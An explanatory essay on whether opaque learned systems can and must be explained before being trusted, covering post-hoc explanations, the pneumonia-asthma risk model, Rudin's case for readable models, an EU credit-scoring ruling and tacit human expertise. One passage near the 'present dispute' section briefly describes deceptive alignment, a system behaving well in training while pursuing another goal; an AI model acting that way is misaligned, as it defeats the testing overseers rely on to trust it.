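# Whether capable learned systems can be explained, and whether they must be before we trust them

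## Why learned skill is hard to explain, and what trust can rest on

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs, and also the name for research that seeks this understanding. The most capable computer systems now have learned skills, which are abilities acquired from examples or feedback without anyone writing down the rules. People have learned skills too, and experts often perform well without being able to put their knowledge into words. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. A system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it gets from one to the other. Any opaque system raises the questions of whether anyone can explain its skill and, if nobody can, what trust in it can rest on.

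### How a neural network learns

Until the 2010s, the dominant approach to artificial intelligence was symbolic AI, in which programs operated on symbols that already meant something to people, such as "red" or "dog" (Demichelis, 2024, *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*). A bank's hand-written program might contain a line that refuses any applicant whose debts exceed half of their income. When the program refuses someone, the programmer can point to the line that caused the refusal.

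A neural network has no such line. It is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the result on, usually after a fixed adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights start at random values. Training feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats these steps with the next example, often for millions of rounds.

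A single unit that estimates a courier's delivery time in minutes can show the arithmetic of training. It multiplies the number of parcels by a weight of 0.5 and the flights of stairs by a weight of 0.3, then adds the results. For two parcels and one flight, the estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 minutes. The delivery took 2 minutes, so the error (estimate minus actual time) is −0.7 and the squared error is 0.49. The slope of the squared error for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, which gives 2 × (−0.7) × 2 = −2.8 for parcels and 2 × (−0.7) × 1 = −1.4 for stairs. Training subtracts a small fraction of each slope, here a twentieth, from its weight. The weights become 0.64 and 0.37, and the new estimate is 1.65 minutes, which halves the error.

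With two weights, a person can still read the result as so many minutes per parcel and so many per flight. This is no longer possible once units feed other units, because a weight deep in the network multiplies a number that is already a blend of many earlier blends. As Demichelis puts it, nobody can know what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. The developers can print every weight, and they know the training procedure exactly, since they wrote it. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The weights have these values because these values made the error small on the training examples, but that is true of every trained network and doesn't explain to a refused applicant why they were refused.

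Writing the rules by hand does not guarantee that anyone can follow them, either. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if there are too many rules, even simple ones, a person cannot work out the decision by thought alone. Physicists met a similar difficulty with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. Some of these simulations were inscrutable in practice, but physicists found them useful and used them anyway, as Crooked Timber (2026) recalls in a discussion of Paul Humphreys, the philosopher who coined the term "epistemic opacity".

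### Predicting an outcome and modelling a process

Statisticians had a version of this argument before deep networks worked well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as the black box, which turns inputs into outcomes. An analyst may want to predict future outcomes or to learn how nature connects them to the inputs. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. The data-modelling culture assumes a form for the inside of the box, for example that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, then estimates the weights and draws conclusions from them. The algorithmic culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on data not used to fit it. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data-modelling culture and 2% to the algorithmic one.

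Breiman's sympathies came from thirteen years as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which compounds contained chlorine, but it had too few trained chemists to study every mass spectrum (a record of the weights of a molecule's fragments). Breiman had spectra for 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 to build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, chosen from 1,500 that drew on what chemists knew about how chlorine shows up in a spectrum. When he tested it on the other 5,000, the tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The same kind of test showed him that a project to forecast Los Angeles ozone a day ahead had failed. It used more than 450 weather variables and seven years of readings, but produced too many false alarms.

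Breiman criticized data models because conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and hold for nature only if the model resembles nature. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the standard checks, and reach different conclusions about what causes what. So a model can be readable and still mislead about the world. A neural network that predicts well has the opposite problem, because it is itself a black box, like the natural process it models. Researchers disagree about whether a readable model must be less accurate.

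### Following a model and explaining it afterwards

"Readable" can mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from the model after the fact. He acknowledged that the division is not absolute.

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. Simulatability concerns the whole model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input, which is easy with the courier unit. Decomposability concerns the parts, and requires each input and each weight to make sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency, for Lipton, concerns the training algorithm. Later writers have changed how the term is used. *Principles and Practice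 of Explainable Machine Learning* applies it to the procedure that leads to an output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its label. A person can understand that procedure even when there are far too many past cases to hold in mind.

A large network fails the tests of simulatability and decomposability, which is why so much work has gone into post-hoc methods. LIME, one of the best known, estimates how much each piece of the input contributed to a single output. It alters the input many times, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the changes. For a photograph, the result is a set of highlighted patches.

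### When a convincing explanation is false

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. An example adapted from the LIME paper shows the difference. An image classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf". Most people would explain the label by pointing to the husky's pointed ears, grey coat and long muzzle, and most listeners would accept that. But every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow, and the classifier had learned to use snow as its sign of a wolf. Pasting the husky onto a grass background would test the two explanations, since the label would change if the classifier relied on the snow but not if it relied on the ears and muzzle.

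Explaining the classifier's decision by the animal's ears and muzzle is a post-hoc rationalisation, a plausible story made up afterwards that doesn't describe what produced the decision. Lipton's term "post-hoc explanation" is wider and also covers faithful explanations, such as highlighting the patch of snow the classifier relied on.

An explanation can be faithful to a system and still be incomplete. In *Importance of Interpretability*, Molnar imagines that his robot vacuum gets stuck and reports an obstacle. The obstacle was there, but there may also have been a low battery, a broken wheel and a software bug that kept sending the machine back to the same spot. *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME, concedes that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Demichelis compares that ideal to the map in Borges's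 story, which is useless because it is as large as the empire it depicts. Every usable explanation leaves something out, and the omission matters if it would have changed the decision of the person relying on the explanation. The vacuum's owner, for example, needed to know about the bug if clearing the floor would not stop the machine from getting stuck again.

### Three grounds for trust

Evidence that a system deserves trust comes from its track record, from checking each output, or from understanding how it produces those outputs.

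We trust much of medicine because of its track record. *The Legibility Problem*, published by Asimov Press, notes that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, although its mechanism is still not fully clear. Molnar gives the example of software that reads addresses off envelopes, which needs no explanation because years of use have shown that it works. A track record gives limited assurance, though. A system with no errors in 1,000 independent test cases may still, at 95% confidence, have an error rate as high as 3 in 1,000, and even that figure assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. The wolf classifier would have done well on photographs from the same collection. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches, missed many of them once search habits changed.

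Checking each output avoids the problem of changed conditions because it doesn't rely on past performance. It works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. Few people could quickly say which two numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does, whether the answer came from a mathematician, a network or a lucky guess. Many other outputs can't be checked in time or by the person using them. A doctor cannot check a forecast of a patient's death before deciding on treatment, and a reader who knows no Finnish cannot check a translation into it. Each check also covers only one output, so the next one must be checked separately.

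Understanding how a system works may warn us about cases nobody has tried, which a record of its past results cannot do. Molnar describes a self-driving car that recognises cyclists chiefly by the two wheels of the bicycle. An engineer who knows this will think of bicycles with side bags that partly cover the wheels. But researchers gain such understanding piecemeal. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons (units) in the early language model GPT-2 XL. Working with newer AI tools, he now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts, according to the same article, that such work can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something else in combination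 with others. Understanding a system also does not show that it works well, since a person can follow every step of the courier unit and still get bad estimates from it.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

The arguments so far treat explanation as a means to reliability. A separate claim is that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it, however accurate the system is. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know whether the bank had her income right, what she could change, and whether the refusal was based on something the law forbids. She can't learn any of this from being told that the system has a 1% error rate. Molnar observes that accuracy in predicting repayment also leaves out the lender's duty not to discriminate, which was not part of the quantity the model was trained to reduce.

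Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit the European Union's 2016 data protection law with a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions, though lawyers have disagreed about how much the text supports this. They also claim that a system with perfect accuracy in every scenario would need no explanations in practice. Anyone who thinks that reasons are owed will reject that claim, at least for decisions about people, because on their view a bank owes a refused applicant its reasons even when the refusal was correct.

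Giving applicants reasons can let them game the score. If they learn that a third credit card lowers it, they can cancel the card, get the loan and then take out another card, without becoming any more likely to repay. The duty to give reasons also requires the ones that actually determined the decision, because merely plausible reasons would lead applicants to contest the wrong thing.

### The present dispute

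Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that the capability of AI systems is growing faster than people's understanding of them. Barez and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and think it may widen as models grow. OpenAI has described AI as "grown more than designed", in a passage quoted in Arbesman's *‘Naches’ for our Machines*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI is becoming harder to understand and control, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

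Afroogh and colleagues think that checking a system's outputs can often replace explaining its internals, and that a decade of post-hoc explanation for ordinary users has mostly failed. They argue that a faithful explanation of a large network is too detailed for users to follow, and that a simpler one misrepresents the network, so users feel that they understand when they do not. They propose instead that communities of qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it, much as clinical trials established acetaminophen (paracetamol) while its mechanism remained incompletely understood. This "verification" combines a record of performance with the checking of outputs.

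In one study, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure with help from a deliberately biased model that came with explanations. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. This is some evidence against explanation as a safeguard, but the drop measures the harm from the biased advice and does not show that the explanations added to it.

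The dilemma is weaker than it looks. It depends partly on how the paper defines its terms. If a simple explanation matched the network completely, the network would no longer count as a black box, so explanations of black boxes are unfaithful, or of unknown faithfulness, by definition. "It was the snow" is simple and leaves out nearly everything about the classifier, but it correctly identifies what the classifier relied on. The argument also does not cover models built to be readable from the start. Bryon Aragam, in Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, maintains that even the biggest network can have interpretability "baked in from the beginning".

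The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Afroogh and colleagues support technical research into the insides of models, but they object to offering its simplified products to users as grounds for trust. They differ from Barez and colleagues on how much outside testing can establish. Barez and colleagues hold that measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing some other goal. A drug does not act differently because it is in a trial, but if an AI system can, a certificate based on test results may not hold once the system is in use.

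## A pneumonia risk model and the price of a readable one

Test results can mislead even when a system is not deceptive. In the 1990s, US researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, did well on test patients. The researchers decided not to use it in real care because a readable model trained on the project's records had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was true in the records, but acting on it would have been dangerous.

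### The records and the models

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home with antibiotics. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to find as many patients as possible who would be safe at home, where treatment is cheaper and more comfortable. They had the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, other diseases, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings, and whether the patient later died in hospital, as about 11% did. The team fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

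The neural network had eight units between its inputs and its output, and about 600 weights. Although this is tiny by present standards, Cooper and colleagues had difficulty inspecting what the network had learned and building medical knowledge into it.

Another of the eight methods produced rules that a person could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low risk. When rules conflict, the program adds up the strength of the rules on each side. The doctors in the project wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die. One set of rules achieved this, labelling 1,521 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. It also labelled most of the survivors high-risk, so it was right about only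 45% of all the patients and would have looked like a bad model if judged by ordinary accuracy.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Lou, Rich Caruana (also a co-author of the 1997 comparison) and colleagues, describes a rule the learner found linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general.

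The records show how often patients died with the treatment they received. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know how often such patients would die without that treatment. Because the records covered only hospital patients, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients, whose risk was low only while they got hospital care.

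Suppose, using invented figures, that 6% of asthma patients die in intensive care, that 25% of them would die if sent home, and that 11% of other patients die in hospital. The records contain the 6% and the 11% but not the 25%, so a model that ranks asthma patients as safer than others fits the records well. It also does well on the test patients, because the hospitals gave them the same care. If doctors then use the model to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients lose the treatment that kept them alive, and a quarter of them die. More records of the same kind would not correct the model, because they would also lack the 25%.

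Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would supply the missing figure, but Cooper and colleagues judged this unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested a trial in which only some doctors would receive the model's advice.

Nobody had seen the asthma rule in the network, but the team inferred that the network had learned it too, since even the less accurate rule learner had. They could have checked by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and they knew of several repairs, such as removing the asthma field and training again. They were more worried about patterns that nobody had thought of. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who may also get aggressive treatment and so look safe in the records. Entering the same patient with and without a pregnancy would expose this pattern, but someone would have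 to suspect it first.

The team used logistic regression instead, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It had learned the same thing about asthma. But anyone could see the negative weight, and changing it to zero or a positive number would correct the error.

### How much accuracy the team gave up

Researchers often compare such models by their AUC, or area under the curve. If every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the higher risk to the patient who died. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

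Caruana and colleagues report that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients and by 0.86 to 0.77 on another set of patients. The wider gap matches the results Cooper, Abraham and colleagues reported in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005). They studied 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and predicted severe complications and emergency admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. Their best model averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each.

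| Model | Readable? | AUC, 14,199 patients (deaths) | AUC, 2,287 patients (deaths and other dire outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | about 0.02 above logistic regression | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | Yes | no AUC reported | 0.851 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | not tested |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects the ones before) | No | 0.849 | not tested |
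| Additive model, single curves | Yes | 0.854 | not tested |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | not tested |

The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 is a poor guide to how much performance we lose by choosing a readable model, because something seems to have gone wrong with that logistic regression. It scored 0.829 when the researchers trained it on 800 patients and only 0.774 when they used all 1,601. They suspect the variable selection method caused the drop. The rule learner came within 0.012 of the network, a difference that chance could explain.

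Cooper and colleagues found that the eight models performed almost equally well on the 14,199 patients. They used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%, and counted how many of those died. At every level, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that a study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to reliably distinguish logistic regression from the other models, depending on the model compared. The team therefore gave up little measurable accuracy when it rejected the network.

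### A model made of curves

The additive models in the table came two decades later, when Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients. An additive model gives each fact about the patient its own curve, reads a score off each curve and adds up the scores. They also allowed a few terms that depend on two facts at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the curve for one fact xⱼ, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of facts, which a coloured map can display. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces.

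The training program first fits one curve for each fact. It then searches for pairs of facts that account for the remaining errors, and uses held-out data to decide how many pairs to keep. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One pairs age with cancer, because cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. With the 46 single-fact curves, the model has 56 graphs.

For an 86-year-old with a fever above 41.5°C whose other terms are all zero, the calculation starts from the baseline of −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1, so the total is −0.847. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^0.847), or 30%. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, the age term is −0.27, the total is −1.467 and the risk is 19%.

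If the 86-year-old also has asthma, the model lowers the risk, because it has learned the old pattern too. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3. The total falls to −1.147 and the predicted risk to 24%. A doctor can spot the negative number in the list of scores and set the term to zero, which brings the risk back to 30% and leaves the other curves unchanged. Removing the asthma column and retraining would be less safe, because the curves for related facts, such as wheezing, might absorb part of the pattern.

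The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had readable models but missed both patterns, so readability helps only if someone with medical knowledge reads the model closely. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the records had no values between 40 and 120, because the database entered a zero for every rate classed as normal.

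*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the new model is about as accurate as the best neural networks of the 1990s. How readable such a model is depends on its size. A person can study this one's 56 graphs one at a time, which makes it decomposable in Lipton's sense, though few people could hold all of it in mind. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. For that model, they showed only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. They also warn that the curves describe correlations. A jump in risk at age 67 might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

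### Rudin's argument against opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth when the stakes are high and the data come as a table with meaningful columns. She thought people should build a readable model from the start rather than explain an opaque one afterwards.

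Rudin argues, as do Afroogh and colleagues, that a simple explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, or it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a patient or defendant can't tell which group they are in. Rudin concludes that opaque models should not be used for such decisions, while Afroogh and colleagues turn to outside testing instead. Her objection is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with a higher income the model would have approved you", can be exactly right, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again with the higher income.

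The rest of her case concerns whether a good readable model exists. Let F be all the models under consideration, L(f) the error of a model f, and f* the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where ε is a loss of accuracy too small to matter. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and Breiman had already borrowed it in his paper on the two cultures. Rudin reasons that if the set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well on records from Broward County, Florida.

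The pneumonia project is consistent with Rudin's argument. One of its eight models needed only nine facts and ten numerical parameters, while the network used all 46 facts and about 600 weights, yet the data barely showed which was better. But Rudin argues only that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. It may not, and even if it does, somebody has to find it.

Models with the same overall accuracy can also make mistakes about different patients. Cooper and colleagues compared five of their models, with each set to classify 60% of patients as survivors. At least one model wrongly predicted survival for 144 patients. Only 33 of these patients were misclassified by all five models, and 58 were misclassified by just one. A hospital that replaces an opaque model with an equally accurate readable one will therefore still change which patients it misjudges.

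### Evidence from other tables

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, of the University of Antwerp and the business school INSEAD, compared opaque and readable classifiers on 90 public datasets in *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* (2022). They found a trade-off between accuracy and readability on 69% of the datasets, usually a small one and occasionally a very large one. Martens and Evgeniou later wrote in Harvard Business Review, with François Candelon, that the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. Both findings can hold if most of the differences are too small to matter in practice. Calling the trade-off a myth goes too far, but the loss of accuracy is often small, and a team can measure it by training both kinds of model on its own data.

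In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues questioned the assumption that people understand the models researchers call readable. They asked people to anticipate a model's output and name its most important input in two public-policy settings. Participants understood the opaque models, which came with explanations, about as well as the readable ones, and more information about a model sometimes made them do worse. These results count against equating short formulas with understanding. But a doctor checking the pneumonia model's graphs for patterns that make no medical sense has a different task. She needs the graphs to show what the model actually computes, and a rough explanation of an opaque model might leave out the asthma pattern.

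The strongest recent challenge to readable models on accuracy comes from large networks pretrained on tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described one, TabPFN, in Nature in 2025. They trained it on millions of artificial tables, so it can take in the labelled rows of a new table and predict the missing labels without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat earlier methods, including boosted trees, by a wide margin. TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks a descendant of the additive pneumonia model below boosted trees and the best pretrained networks.

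These results weaken Rudin's claim about accuracy, which depends on a readable model being nearly as accurate as the best available one, because the best models have improved. But a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps in accuracy are, and a hospital might accept a small one. A more accurate model would not have solved the asthma problem either. A pretrained network given the pneumonia records would probably also predict that asthma patients survive, because they did in those records.

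### Why images and text are different

Each column in the pneumonia table means something to a doctor, so she can judge whether the curve for age makes sense. A photograph supplies only the brightness and colour of its pixels, and no single pixel means anything on its own. A curve relating one pixel's brightness to the chance that the picture contains a bicycle would be easy to read but almost useless, because if the camera moves slightly, a pixel that showed part of a wheel now shows the road.

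Adding terms for pairs of pixels does not help much. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, and a wheel is an arrangement of many more than two pixels. Text is similarly difficult, because "bank" means something different near "river" than near "loan", and a "not" early in a sentence can reverse the meaning of what follows. A network trained on images or text has to build its own meaningful quantities from the raw input, and most of its opacity comes from this.

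Rudin's group has tried to extend readable models to images. Some of its networks classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, so a person can see which beak or wing the network matched. But a deep network still computes the similarity, and the parts it scores as similar may not look similar to a person. Researchers have also measured a loss of capability in language models that are constrained to be easier to read. The pneumonia result is therefore good evidence about tables with meaningful columns, but only weak evidence about other kinds of data.

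### The duty to give reasons

The pneumonia team wanted a readable model so that they could avoid harming patients. People refused credit have a separate claim to an explanation, and the EU's highest court set out part of what that claim covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in calculating her score.

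The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK more. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the decision, saying the agency had done enough, though it had added nothing to its earlier answer. CK challenged the city's refusal before an administrative court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. He said this included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the agency's explanation. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU's data protection law.

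According to the Court of Justice's summary of its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

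Under these requirements, a plausible story about CK's finances would fail if the score had depended on her age and address, because the explanation has to describe what the agency actually did. A printout of a network's weights would be faithful but would fail because CK could not understand it. With an additive score, the agency could comply fairly easily by listing each factor and the points it added or subtracted. A company with an opaque model could rerun it with one item changed and report truthfully whether the refusal became an approval. That would answer part of CK's question, but a few reruns would not show how the model combined all her data.

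A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. An Austrian provision denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The right to an explanation concerns automated decisions, so CK would not be owed one under it if a clerk had turned her down on a hunch.

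## Human experts who cannot say how they know

A clerk's hunch about a customer may come from prejudice or from years of seeing who pays and who doesn't, and the clerk may be unable to tell which. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He thought that all knowledge rests partly on skills that people have but cannot put into words.

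### Polanyi's claim and the limits of programming

Polanyi's best-known example is face recognition. Someone can pick an acquaintance out of a million people, but usually can't say what about the eyes, nose and mouth distinguishes that face. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described how a cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall. For a given tilt, the tightness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the curve must be four times as tight. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the formula would not keep a beginner upright.

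In 2014 the economist David Autor named the idea "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Traditional programming requires someone to write down every step of a task. Computers replaced many clerks and production workers because their procedures could be written down. Programmers could not automate work that people did without knowing their own rules. This included manual work such as cleaning a cluttered room, which takes constant small adjustments, and abstract work such as persuading a client. Autor thought this helped to explain why well-paid professional jobs and low-paid manual jobs had both grown while the jobs in between declined. Neural networks have since learned many tasks of this kind from examples, but their skill is as hard to explain as the human expert's.

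### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but obvious signs such as the comb appear only about a month after hatching. In the 1920s, people in Japan discovered how to tell the sexes apart on the first day by a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers look at it for about half a second and sort around 1,000 chicks an hour, with over 98% accuracy. Many say they often don't know how they decide. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one sexer's remark about a bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

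In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the sexers were looking at. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 pictures of chicks' vents. Comparing the circled areas, they saw a bump that was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. Other sexers had come close to describing it, calling males "round" and females "pointy". But none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, which had consisted of sexing live birds while an expert checked the results.

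The researchers then asked students and academics who knew nothing about chicks to sort the 18 pictures. Half of them then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to find the bump and what shape to look for. Male bumps look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and female ones look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Both groups then sorted the same pictures again in a different order.

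| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | none |

The professionals did much worse than at work, partly because the pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types. A sexer with a live chick can also squeeze the bump to see its shape better. When weighted by how common each type is, the scores rise to 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices. The instruction also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. The correlation between their scores and the professionals' on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that the professionals rely on the same difference in shape as the instructed novices.

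The 84% is probably somewhat too high, because Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures they used to test it. The sheet also can't teach anyone to handle a chick, and the researchers doubted that their novices would match professionals in a hatchery. In some rare types the shape of the bump is hard to make out, and the researchers think sexers recognise these from similar birds they have seen. The professionals estimated that they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy but more than three years to reach their best, with much of the extra time spent on rare types. Even so, the novices learned from a minute of reading a large part of a visual skill that the sexers had learned only by practice.

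### Commanders at a fire

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a report for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers who directed crews at fires. The officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, described 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story of an incident. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked, for each point where the officer could have acted differently, what the options had been and how the officer had chosen.

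Klein's team identified 156 decisions, of which the officers had made 132 in under a minute. Klein had expected them to weigh options against each other, but they had done this for only 18 decisions. In 127 cases they had recognised the situation as a familiar type and known at once what to do. In the other 11 they had to invent a plan. Few of the officers felt that they had been choosing between options.

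Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how the familiar pattern brings one plausible action to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out in the building at hand. The commander gives the order if the action would work, adjusts it if it has a flaw, and turns to the next most plausible action only if the flaw is hard to fix. The search stops at the first workable plan, so it is much faster than listing and scoring every option.

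One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed that the combination of heat, noise and the water's effect didn't match a typical house fire. Their explanation fits what he remembered, but nobody can test it by repeating the fire with more noise.

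The interviews relied on officers' memories, some of fires more than five years earlier, and people can be wrong about why they acted. The researchers did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. To guard against one bias, they asked about deliberate comparison first and considered other accounts only when they found none. The interviews are evidence of how experienced officers make decisions, but the researchers did not study whether those decisions were correct.

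### What chess masters remember

Chess provides firmer evidence because researchers can measure skill from the results of games instead of relying on what players say about their thinking. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot discovered that world-class players found good moves much sooner than weaker but still strong players, without examining many more moves. He judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

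De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters got nearly every piece right. Players one rank below master got about 72% right, good amateurs about half, and novices about a third. William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether masters simply had better memories by putting the same pieces on random squares. Everyone, from master to novice, then remembered only about three or four pieces. The masters' advantage came from familiarity with how pieces stand in real games.

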